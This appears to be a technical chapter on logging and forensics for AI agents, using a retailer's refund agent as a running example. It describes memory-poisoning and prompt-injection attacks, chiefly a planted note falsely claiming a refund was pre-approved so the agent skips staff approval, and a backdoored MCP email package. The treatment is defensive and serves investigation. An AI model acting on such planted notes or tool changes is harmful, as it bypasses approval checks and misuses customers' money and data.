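To rebuild the refund agent's memory as it stood at 11:20 on 17 September, staff start with an empty memory and apply every journal entry up to that time. If they have a full copy from the previous midnight, they can start there and apply only the entries between midnight and 11:20. If someone deletes note 412 after the alarm, the journal gains a deletion entry but keeps the original, so the rebuilt memory for 17 September still includes the note. Midnight copies alone are less reliable, because an agent could write a note at 10:00, act on it at 11:00 and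 delete it at noon, and no copy would contain it.

The rebuilt memory shows what the agent could have retrieved, but what it did retrieve also depends on the search software, so the manifest should record that software's version too.

Each memory entry should have tags for its source, its writer and how far to trust it. The source and writer can differ. For example, the harness wrote note 412, but the words came from a customer's email. If the note were tagged only with its writer, it would look like the agent's own work.

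### How tags survive a summary

Many harnesses condense old notes to save space, which can remove their tags. Suppose the retailer's harness merges note 412 with twenty others into a new note, "Refunds for damaged items are usually pre-approved". The agent did write that sentence, but unless the harness also records which notes the agent read when writing it, the new note's history will not include the customer's email.

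*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system that keeps this connection. Each entry includes its writer, hashes of the original source and of the context at the time of writing, a trust level and a digital signature. It also lists its "parents", the earlier entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. The journal is append-only, and deleting an entry adds a marker with the reason. Because the journal contains hashes, an operator can use it to prove that a deleted entry existed but not to restore the text. An operator who wants to rebuild memory must keep the text as well.

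MemLineage has four trust levels, from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external, such as a web page or a stranger's message), with 1 and 2 for trusted and untrusted material that the agent derived from other entries. For each parent *p* of a new entry *c*, the system estimates a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the entry. The new entry then takes the worst trust level among its influential parents:

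trust(*c*) = max trust(*p*), over all parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*

The operator chooses the threshold *τ*. If the email has level 3 and its influence on the summary exceeds *τ*, the summary also gets level 3, and so does any later summary that draws heavily on it.

Influence is hard to estimate. The simplest method gives everything in the context a weight of 1. It doesn't lose tags as long as the harness lists every parent, but it spreads them widely. Nearly every session at the retailer begins with a customer's message, so nearly every note would be tagged external and the tag would distinguish very little. More selective methods use a second model to judge each parent's influence, or measure it inside the agent's own model, which requires access to that model's weights.

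Selective methods can lose a tag after several rewrites. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 percent with each rewrite, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the external tag survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. An entry with no influential parent gets the trusted level by default, so the fifth summary would be marked trusted. They conclude that five rewrites call for a threshold of 0.10 or lower under this schedule. The weights came from a script, and a real model's scores could fall faster or slower. An attacker might also manipulate the judging model into giving a parent a low score. Operators can change the default to untrusted, but they will get more false alarms.

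MemLineage also blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, when they depend on untrusted memory. In a scripted test of three kinds of memory attack, all three succeeded without a defense, two succeeded against signatures alone, and none succeeded against MemLineage. The test confirms that the rules work as designed, but no language model made decisions in it.

A test with live models is closer to the retailer's situation. In the first session, the agent summarized an outside document into memory, and in the second it retrieved only the summary. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 2 of 10 trials without the defense and in none with it, while GPT-5.2 never attempted the action. With so few trials, the true failure rate for GPT-5.3-Codex under MemLineage could be as high as 16 percent. MemLineage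 also depends on the harness and the signing keys being intact.

Even if the system blocks nothing, an investigator can use the list of parents to trace a poisoned entry back through several summaries.

### Checking a note against what happened

A source tag doesn't show whether a note is true. Note 412 contains the claim that a refund is pre-approved, and a genuine staff note could use the same words. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studies attacks of this kind, in which a planted note contains no command but suggests that a required safety step has already taken place, so the agent skips it.

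Their defense relies on a separate ledger of the safety steps that actually ran, and ignores the wording of memory. Only the software that carries out those steps can write to the ledger. Each entry includes an authentication code computed with a secret key from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code, so someone without the key cannot add or alter an entry unnoticed. When the agent proposes to skip a step, the harness searches the ledger for that step and subject. If it finds no match, or if the ledger has been damaged, it performs the step.

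At the retailer, the safety step is staff approval and the subject is order 58213. The ledger has no approval for that order, so the harness would have sent the $140 request to staff despite the note. An approval for another customer's order would not have counted. When Rahman and Kim removed the check on the subject, an attacker could reuse a genuine event from a different case.

They tested the defense on a medical-records agent, a question-answering agent and a purchasing agent. The planted notes implied in ordinary language that the step was done. They ran 300 trials per model for each defense. SENTINEL, an earlier defense, filters notes for suspicious wording.

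| Model | No defense | SENTINEL | Proof-of-Execution Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 295 attacks succeeded | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 294 | 297 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 133 | 133 | 0 |

Signing the notes didn't help either, because the attacker was using a component that had permission to write to memory. A valid signature shows which component wrote a note, and a compromised component can sign a false one. The ledger stopped the attacks without blocking legitimate work in any of the nine combinations of model and task.

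All three models are old by 2026 standards, which matters more for the attack rates than for the defense because the ledger check does not depend on the model's judgment. The defense's main limit is that it protects only the actions the harness checks. If the harness checks the ledger before refunds but not before discount codes, a planted note can still produce an improper discount. A past event also counts indefinitely unless the operator sets an expiry date, so an approval from March could justify a refund in September.

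*AgentDFIR* applies a similar rule to evidence after the fact. It labels an action "reported" if only the model's text mentions it, "observed" if the transcript contains a tool call, and "corroborated" if independent records from the computer or network confirm it.

### Tools: pinning, hashing and postmark-mcp

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that provides tools and a written description of each. A tool's description and its code can change separately, so the operator has to version both.

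Pinning a package means installing one exact version, preferably with a hash of the package file so that the installer rejects anything else. Hashing a tool's description means storing its hash when someone approves the tool and comparing that with the current description's hash each time the agent connects. At the retailer, that comparison would have flagged the 12 September edit in the next session.

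According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, the protocol has no built-in way to verify that a tool is unchanged since its approval. The catalog recommends storing hashes of approved descriptions and explicitly approving every new version. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers sign their tool definitions and issue a new signed version for any change. Users would have to approve each new version.

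Investigators can learn little about a server's past versions from the public MCP registry. In August 2026, Kraishan (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the registry and their 72,606 version records, none of which included the tools' definitions. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6 percent had silently changed what they advertised, for example by rewriting a description under the same name. Most such edits may be harmless. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping their registry name, and MCP does not notify users who have already installed the server. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) suggests a public, append-only log of tool definitions, like the one that exists for website certificates, but only as a direction for future design.

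The postmark-mcp case shows what can be detected with each kind of record. In September 2025 a package of that name on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark had no connection with the package. Koi, the security company that found the problem, reported that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

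A manifest with the package version and hash would have shown the switch to 1.0.16 and the first run that used it. The mail server's independent log would have shown the extra recipient. Comparing tool descriptions would not have revealed the change, because only the one line of code changed. The agent's trajectory log would not have revealed it either, because the tool added the extra recipient after the agent supplied its arguments.

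Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept the backdoor out. But a team that started with 1.0.16 and pinned that would have locked the backdoor in, so someone has to inspect a version before pinning it. Keeping a copy of the package also matters, because the public one can disappear. The developer deleted postmark-mcp from npm after Koi made contact, though this did not remove it from users' machines.

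Accounts of the timing differ. Koi described a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, and estimated 1,500 downloads a week. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the package was uploaded on 15 September, that the malicious version followed on 17 September, and that downloads totaled 1,643. If those dates are right, all the clean versions came out within about two days. Koi guessed that 300 organizations were affected by assuming that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September and confirms that 1.0.16 was the first malicious version. A user's own manifests would show when the package first ran on their system, which is the date that matters most to them.

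### When a pinned tool still changes

A tool can also behave differently while its version stays the same, for instance because it relies on an outside service. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses despite pinned versions, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled.

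Their method is to record a tool's responses to a bank of test inputs when someone approves the tool, then later repeat a random selection of those tests and compare the results. Before comparing them, the software removes details that always vary, such as timestamps. If the tool's responses are otherwise constant and a change affects its responses to 5 percent of inputs, 60 random tests will catch at least one difference with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent.

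The method works only if the test inputs trigger the difference. In one experiment, two of the altered tools matched the original on every test in the bank, so they always passed. In a trial with an agent, the checks cut the number of tasks with corrupted tool data from 15 to 9 out of 16. The tests also compare only responses, so they would have missed postmark-mcp if it returned the usual success message while it copied the email. Some tools are also awkward to test. The retailer can safely repeat an order lookup, but it would need a test account to test refunds.

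### Models: snapshots, aliases and lineage records

The retailer cannot hash its model because the provider runs it and does not share the files, so the manifest has to rely on the model's name. A dated snapshot name, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one release, but the provider can move an alias, such as gpt-4o or the retailer's "latest", to another release. When the provider moved "latest" on 9 September, the retailer's configuration file and its hash stayed the same.

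Requesting the dated name prevents such a switch until the provider retires the snapshot. The retailer then has to choose a replacement and records the change in its configuration history. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can identify the model by hashing its files instead of relying on its name.

Machine-learning teams already have good ways to record how they made a model. Experiment trackers such as MLflow log the code, data, settings and scores of each training run. Developers can sign a model's files so that users can detect later changes. Build records list the source code and the process that produced a software package.

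W3C PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from, provides a common vocabulary for such histories. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains its three core classes: entities are data, activities are processes, and agents are the people or software responsible for them. In these terms, the email of 2 September and note 412 are entities, and the session that turned the email into the note is an activity. The refund agent and the employee who edited the tool description are both agents. An extension called PROV-ML covers model training and evaluation. *PROV-AGENT* notes that earlier extensions for software agents predate today's AI agents and lack some of the concepts needed for them.

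PROV can express that an agent used a document, generated a note or derived one note from another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that PROV has no direct way to express that one text supports or contradicts another, because that requires comparing what they mean. A PROV record could therefore link note 412 to the lamp refund, but an investigator would still have to notice that the note contradicts the $100 rule.

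Most of these records stop when the developer releases the model. The provider's tracker may show exactly how the 9 September version was trained, but the retailer cannot see the tracker, and it contains nothing about the retailer's memory or tools. A signature on a model's files does not show when a particular customer began to use them. The run manifest covers the period after release, and the model's version name is often the only link between the manifest and the earlier history.

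### Changes that a manifest can miss

In a staged rollout, a provider or operator sends a small share of traffic to a new version before switching everyone over. Suppose the provider had moved 10 percent of the refund agent's sessions to the new model on 5 September. About 30 sessions a day would have used it, but a single daily manifest would usually have shown the old version. Over-limit refunds could have started to rise before 9 September, and staff would have wrongly ruled out the new model as the cause. Recording a manifest for every run solves this if the provider reports which version answered. Each call in a session needs its own version name, because the calls may go to different versions.

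A server-side flag is a switch that changes how software behaves without changing its code. An operator might use one to turn on a new method of searching memory for some customers. The harness keeps the same hash, and the manifest doesn't include the flag's value unless the harness logs it during each run. If the flag is on the provider's servers, the retailer may not know it exists.

Providers can also make undisclosed changes without changing the version name. They might alter the software that runs the model, reduce its numerical precision to save money or add a safety filter. The manifest would stay the same. Chen and colleagues point to Model Equality Testing, a statistical method that compares a provider's responses with a reference sample to check whether the provider is still serving a trusted model. The retailer could do something similar by saving responses to a fixed set of refund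 requests and repeating those requests regularly. Since the model's output is partly random, staff would have to compare many responses to each request. A clear difference would show that something behind the version name had changed between two test dates, but not what.

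## What full records cost in storage and privacy

A run manifest takes up about a kilobyte, so the retailer can afford to keep one for every session for years. The assembled contexts are far larger, because the harness sends the whole conversation again with each model call. They also contain most of the private text. The retailer loses its only exact record of what the model read if it discards them early, but keeping them all creates an archive of customers' messages that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

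### How repeated context adds up

Suppose the first call in a session has a context of *c* tokens, and each later call adds *g* tokens, mostly the model's last reply and the result of any tool it called. Call number *k* then has a context of *c* + *g*(*k* − 1) tokens. Adding up all *n* calls gives the amount that a harness stores if it saves every context whole:

*nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens

A harness can instead save the starting context once, and after that only what each call adds:

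*c* + *g*(*n* − 1) tokens

A log that saves each message once also has to save the model's final reply, which never enters a later context, but that reply is small. Storage for this kind of log grows in proportion to the number of calls, while storage for a log that saves the full context at every call grows with the square of that number, so the gap widens as sessions get longer.

A coding agent's context might start at 20,000 tokens and grow by 1,500 tokens per call over a session of 80 calls. Saving the full context at every call takes 6.34 million tokens, or about 25 MB at four bytes per token, which is roughly the average for English text. Saving the starting context once and then only the additions takes 138,500 tokens, or 0.55 MB. A company that runs 100,000 such sessions a day and keeps the records for 180 days would store 18 million sessions, which take up about 456 TB with the first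 method and 10 TB with the second.

The refund agent's sessions are much shorter. A session with five calls, starting at 6,000 tokens of context and growing by 500 per call, takes up 140 KB even when the harness saves the full context of every call. Six months of sessions at 300 a day come to less than 8 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick, so the retailer has no financial reason to discard anything.

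### Measured sessions from TraceLab

*TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, examines what coding agents send to their models in real use. Its logs come from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. They cover 4,265 sessions, with 357,161 model calls and 54.9 billion input tokens.

The averages are close to the values in the example, with about 84 calls per session and growth of about 1,800 tokens per call. With a starting context of 20,000 tokens, the formula predicts 7.9 million tokens per session, but the models received 12.9 million. The prediction is too low largely because the total depends on the square of the number of calls, so a few long sessions raise the average sharply. The median session had 15 calls that followed a tool result, but 1 percent of sessions had more than 1,100. A company that plans for a typical session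 will therefore buy too little storage.

A larger release of the same data, on the SyFI TraceLab website, covers 8,058 sessions up to 24 July 2026. The table applies both sets of measurements to the company with 18 million stored sessions. The measured growth excludes each session's starting context, so the figures for additions include an assumed 20,000 tokens per session. The monthly cost assumes a round price of $20 per terabyte.

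| Basis | Per session, whole | Per session, additions | 18 million sessions, whole | 18 million sessions, additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 25 MB | 0.55 MB | 456 TB, $9,100 a month | 10 TB, $200 a month |
| TraceLab, June 2026 | 51 MB | 0.65 MB | 927 TB, $18,500 a month | 12 TB, $230 a month |
| TraceLab, July 2026 | 57 MB | 0.65 MB | 1,020 TB, $20,400 a month | 12 TB, $230 a month |

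Only about 1 percent of the tokens in each release were new to the session, so saving only the additions shrinks the total about 80-fold.

Even the larger storage bills are small compared with the cost of running the agents. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the model calls in an average session cost $9.70 at list prices. Storing that session's contexts in full for six months would add about 0.6 cents. Indexing the records so that staff can search them costs extra, and averages will differ for other kinds of agent. But storage would have to be hundreds of times more expensive to come close to the model fees, so its cost usually doesn't justify deleting contexts after a week.

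### Compaction, images and large tool results

Compaction shrinks the context, so it limits how much a harness stores when it saves the full context of every call. SyFI TraceLab plots individual sessions call by call, and the input grows towards the model's limit, drops sharply at a compaction, then grows again. In the June data, 9.7 percent of sessions included at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each.

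A harness that saves only additions has to save a new starting context after each compaction. If that context is 20,000 tokens long, this adds an average of about 4 percent to storage. The more serious risk is reconstructing the context incorrectly. In Codex, 31 percent of the calls that began with a user's message had a shorter context than the call before, mostly because of removals much smaller than a compaction. The figure for Claude Code was under 2 percent. An investigator who rebuilt a Codex context by combining the saved additions would include text that had already been removed.

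The harness should log each addition, removal and replacement in the agent's context, and save a hash of the full context for every call. An investigator can then rebuild a context from the logged pieces and check that its hash matches the saved one. The hashes add 32 bytes of storage per call.

The rule of four bytes per token doesn't hold for images, because a model may count a picture as a thousand or so tokens while the file takes up hundreds of kilobytes. Suppose an agent that browses the web adds a 500 KB screenshot to its context before every call after the first in an 80-call session. The screenshots take up about 40 MB if the harness saves each one once, but about 1.6 GB if it saves the whole context for every call.

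A tool result can also be much larger than the part that reaches the model. If a tool returns a 10 MB file and the harness passes on only the first page, the complete result takes as much space as the additions from 15 average sessions. The harness can store the file once under its hash and log which part it passed on. Agents often read the same file repeatedly, so this usually saves a lot of space.

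### Ways to keep less

A company can keep partial records in several ways, each of which makes some investigations impossible. The table uses the June TraceLab averages and the same 100,000 sessions a day.

| Scheme | Storage | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Every context whole for 180 days | 927 TB | Causes that entered more than 180 days before the alarm |
| Repeated content once, for 180 days | 12 TB | The same, plus any context with a lost or damaged piece |
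| Random 10 percent of sessions, for 180 days | 1.2 TB | Usually, tracing a single planted message |
| One hash per call, no text, for 180 days | 0.05 TB | Reading any text that nobody else kept |
| Everything for 30 days, longer after an alarm | 2 TB | Causes that entered more than 30 days before the alarm |

Storing repeated content once loses the least information, but it makes many contexts depend on the same stored piece. If the only copy of the refund agent's instructions becomes unreadable, part of every context that included them is also lost. The company therefore needs backups of the shared pieces.

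Sampling works well for measuring rates but badly for tracing a cause to its source. A 10 percent sample of the refund agent's sessions would show roughly when over-limit refunds began to rise, provided there were enough of those refunds. But the harness read the planted email in a single session on 2 September, and the sample would have a 90 percent chance of missing that session. The chance of keeping both that session and any particular refund it led to is only 1 percent.

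The retailer can improve those odds by keeping every session in which the agent wrote to its memory, plus a random tenth of the rest. Between 8 and 12 September, the agent added 39 notes to its memory in about 1,200 sessions. If each note came from a different session, the agent wrote to memory in about 3 percent of sessions, and the retailer would need about 13 percent of full storage. The sessions kept would always include the one on 2 September. The retailer could also keep every session with a refund above $100. Rules like these work only for causes that someone anticipated. If a planted instruction changed the agent's tone but left no trace in memory or payments, its session would be kept only if it fell in the random tenth.

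Staff can use a hash to check a copy of a text, but not to recover the text itself. If the customer still has the email of 2 September, staff can hash that copy and compare the result with the log. A match would prove that the harness received exactly that text. Each piece, such as an email or a note, needs its own hash, because nobody could supply an exact copy of an entire context from memory. Hashing hides short texts poorly. There are only 100,000 five-digit order numbers, so anyone with the log could hash them all in under a second and find the one that matches. Computing the hashes with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

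Short retention with longer holds works only if the retention period is at least as long as the gap between a problem's entry and its detection, which was 18 days at the retailer. With a 14-day limit, an order on 20 September to stop deletion would have saved the records from 6 September onwards, which include the model update and the edited tool description but not the email. Staff would have found note 412 in the agent's memory without being able to read the email behind it, and they might have given the two later changes too much weight because the evidence for them had survived.

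Any fixed retention period causes a problem for memory notes, because the agent can keep using a note long after the log of the session that produced it has expired. The retailer can avoid this by having the harness keep that log for as long as the note, or any summary of it, remains in memory. This adds little storage if only 3 percent of sessions write notes, but some customers' messages would stay on file for years, and the retailer would have to justify that.

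### What a full context exposes

The context for the lamp refund included note 412, which came from another customer's email. A log filed under one person's name can therefore contain someone else's information. A request to erase one customer's data may affect hundreds of other customers' sessions, and staff can find those sessions only if the harness recorded which notes it retrieved for each call.

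Many of the people in an agent's records never chose to use it. An assistant that manages an inbox reads mail from its owner's friends, doctors and clients. A coding agent may open a file of passwords while looking for something else, and the whole file goes into the log as a tool result. Customers also volunteer information that a company would not have asked for, such as the illness that kept them from returning a lamp on time.

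Much of a trace is sensitive. Before anyone uploads a session to SyFI TraceLab, the site's software removes prompts, replies, shell commands, file contents, search queries, file paths and usernames. It keeps the model's name, token counts, tool names, timings and the size of each message, and replaces the names of people and projects with random identifiers. An investigator could use what remains to date a model switch or a compaction, but not to find out whether a planted sentence was in the context. The original logs, which Claude Code and Codex save on the user's machine by default, also include messages, tool arguments and tool results. According to Zhu and colleagues, the text of the model's reasoning is encrypted in these logs.

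### Redaction, destroyable keys and approved access

Redaction removes or replaces private details before the harness writes the log. If it always replaces a given customer's name with the same label, staff can still follow that customer through several sessions. Anyone who steals the log gets much less private information. But automatic redaction misses details in free text, such as a neighbor's name or a description of a house, and it can remove evidence. For example, the false claim that a refund was "pre-approved" might have named a manager, and staff would want to check whether that manager exists. A redacted context also differs from the text the model received, so replaying it may produce a different result.

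Encryption with destroyable keys keeps the exact text but lets staff erase it later. The harness creates a separate key for each customer, stores the keys away from the log and encrypts each customer's text before saving it. To erase a customer's data, staff destroy that customer's key, which makes every copy of the text unreadable, including copies on backup tapes that would be hard to edit. The log doesn't change, so this works with an append-only journal. If the harness computes its integrity hashes from the encrypted text, they still match after the key is destroyed.

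The scheme fails if a backup also contains the keys. The harness must also identify which customer each text belongs to, and a summary that the agent wrote from twenty customers' notes belongs to no single one of them. Recording each note's parents, as MemLineage does, at least lets staff find the summaries that a deleted email influenced. With separate keys, the harness must store identical text from two customers twice, but this adds little storage because most repetition occurs within a session. The company can encrypt its own instructions and tool descriptions under one shared key.

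Until staff destroy a key, anyone who holds it can read the text, so the company also has to control access. With logged, approved access, an investigator states a reason for opening a record, a second person approves the request, and the system records who read what. This method preserves all of the evidence, but its protection depends on people following the procedure, and it doesn't protect records from a court order or an intruder who gains an approver's account.

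The retailer's staff can count refunds from a redacted copy, which needs no approval. They need the exact text only to trace a particular refund or replay a call, and keeping an encrypted copy that they need approval to open is worth the delay in those cases. A company that keeps only the redacted copy cannot replay calls exactly.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September. Claude runs on Amazon, Nvidia and Google hardware, each of which needs its own optimizations. A customer's manifest would not have shown these bugs.

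Diagnosis was slow partly because privacy controls kept engineers from reading the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes a passage explaining that internal controls limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those users have not reported as feedback.

The postmortem also described obstacles unrelated to privacy. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An unofficial summary, learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, adds that each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent infrastructure changes.

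Neither account gives the number of days the privacy controls added, so it would be wrong to blame them for the whole delay. Some of the missing evidence was not private. A dated list of infrastructure changes and a record of which hardware handled each request could have helped engineers match complaints to causes without opening any conversations. They would still have needed examples of bad output to reproduce the bugs. A company can get some by asking users who complain for permission to read their conversations. The retailer could do the same with customers who report a strange reply, although someone who has received an improper refund is unlikely to complain.

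### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A lawsuit can also change how long a company keeps its records. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. On 13 May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, since they might contain evidence. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted that the order covered supposedly temporary chats and outputs to paying customers whose software calls the model through an API, which OpenAI had kept for 30 days. Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

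According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and the ordinary API. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. API customers with zero-retention agreements were also exempt because OpenAI never stored their prompts or outputs. OpenAI appealed, arguing that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. Meanwhile, it kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

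OpenAI and the news organizations agreed to end the blanket duty to preserve ChatGPT output (Mealey's, *OpenAI, News Plaintiffs Reach Agreement Ending ChatGPT Output Preservation*, 2025). Judge Ona Wang's order of 9 October released OpenAI from preserving new logs from 26 September (Engadget, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). OpenAI still had to keep most of the data it had already saved, with an exception, quoted by TechRound, for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. TechRound reports that OpenAI also had to preserve data linked to more than 90 websites that the plaintiffs had flagged. In its October update, OpenAI confirmed that it still held some user data from April to September 2025.

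Text that users had deleted stayed on OpenAI's servers for more than four months. Any company that keeps full contexts runs a similar risk, because a court can order it to keep any records it still has past their planned deletion. Encrypting the records with keys that can be destroyed doesn't remove this risk, since destroying a key after such an order would destroy evidence. The preserved logs also couldn't be used to investigate agent behavior, because OpenAI could use them only to meet its legal obligations.

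### How long model providers keep their copies

Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Some API features also store conversations so that a customer's application can continue them, for a period that depends on the feature and the customer's settings. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI erases it within 30 days. Enterprise customers set their own retention periods. Anthropic's default retention period in 2025 was also 30 days.

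Both companies offered zero-retention agreements in 2025. These agreements protect customers from the provider's staff, from anyone who breaks into the provider's systems and, as the New York Times case showed, from some court orders. They also remove the provider's independent copy of what the model received, so a company that signs one has more reason to run its own gateway.

### The EU AI Act and the GDPR

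The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal rules on these records, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A refund agent would probably not be in that category. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or puts its own name on it, from the deployer, which uses the system. An agent's provider is often a different company from the provider of the model inside it.

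*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help identify risks and substantial modifications and help monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It does not specify full prompts or contexts for other systems, so a company could plausibly comply with a log that could never show why an agent's behavior changed.

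Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text of *Article 19* reproduced by activeMind.legal. Deployers have the same minimum under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission. Both articles allow other periods where EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

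According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

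Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the refund agent were a high-risk system, deleting note 412 from the live memory to see whether the refunds stopped could break this rule, whereas replaying a saved call on a separate copy would not alter the system.

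Most of these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the parts of the Act that contain Articles 12, 19 and 26 but did not change the wording of those articles.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
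| 19 | Providers keep logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployers keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents | Same dates |
| 73 | Providers report and investigate serious incidents | 2 August 2026 on paper; in practice probably the same dates as above |

The date for Article 73 is less clear because the amendment did not postpone its chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives the two later dates for incident reporting. The bank's reading makes practical sense because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, and until they apply it is hard to identify any system the duty covers. The draft guidance on reporting in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation of 26 September 2025 predates the amendment.

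Many existing agents may be exempt from the logging rules for even longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An older agent could therefore have to keep logs if a new model version counts as a significant design change.

The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers only the systems that the AI Office itself supervises, mainly those whose developer also built the underlying model and those that are part of very large online platforms. The AI Office, like a court, can now make these companies suspend routine deletion.

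Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already bars a company from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. It sets no number of days, so the company has to choose a period and be able to defend it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 confirms that, apart from two narrow exceptions, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. In December 2026, a European company that runs a high-risk agent therefore faces a legal limit on how long it keeps personal data in its logs, but no minimum yet under these articles of the AI Act.

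Once the minimum applies, the two laws will be easier to reconcile than they look. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six months a "legal baseline" for a company's retention schedule. The baseline covers the system's automatic logs, which need not contain every word that the model read. A company could keep manifests, tool calls and timestamps for six months or more and delete the full contexts after 30 days, unless an alarm gives it a reason to keep them longer. Keeping full contexts for six months is also defensible if the company can show that content in its agent's memory can take that long to cause harm, but it is much harder to justify on the grounds that the contexts might be useful one day.

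The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for data that a company needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Suppose the customer who sent the 2 September email asks the retailer to delete it. If the request arrives on 10 September, before anyone suspects a problem, the retailer would probably have to agree and would lose its record of the entry point. After 20 September, it could refuse if it needed the email for a claim to recover the money.

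## Keeping records intact before and after an alarm

The record of the lamp refund is useful on 20 September only if it hasn't changed since 17 September. An employee who made a bad edit might want to change a log, an intruder might want to delete one, and an agent with enough access could do either. Ordinary faults can also destroy records. Most of the protection has to be in place before an alarm, because nobody can prove afterwards that an unprotected file wasn't changed. After the alarm, staff have to copy the remaining evidence before it disappears.

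### Linking records with hashes

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it, so its own hash depends on everything earlier in the log. The table shows three of the refund agent's records from 17 September, with each hash cut to four characters.

| Record | Contents | Previous record's hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:02, order 58207, $35 | none | a3f1 |
| 2 | 11:20, order 58213, $140 | a3f1 | 77c0 |
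| 3 | 11:41, order 58221, $60 | 77c0 | 1e9b |

Suppose someone changes $140 to $40 in record 2. The hash of that record changes to, say, d852, but record 3 still contains the old hash, 77c0. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with record 3 also causes a mismatch.

The end of the chain is weaker because no later record contains the hash of record 3, so someone could alter or delete that record without causing a mismatch. Someone who can rewrite the whole file could also change record 2, put the new hash, d852, into record 3 and recompute every hash after that. The chain would then be consistent but contain a false refund. Staff could detect this only by comparing the latest hash, 1e9b, with a copy that the forger couldn't change.

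### Merkle trees, signatures and published digests

Sending a hash to a safe place after every record would be slow, so systems usually send one per batch. A Merkle tree reduces a batch to a single hash, the root, which changes if any record changes. For four records, the software hashes each record, hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results together to get the root.

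The retailer can also use the tree to prove that one record belongs to a batch without showing the others. For record 2, an auditor needs the record itself, the hash of record 1, and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor can recompute the root from these and compare it with the saved root. For a batch of 100 records, the proof needs seven hashes, or 224 bytes. The retailer could use such a proof to show a court the $140 refund without disclosing the other 99 records.

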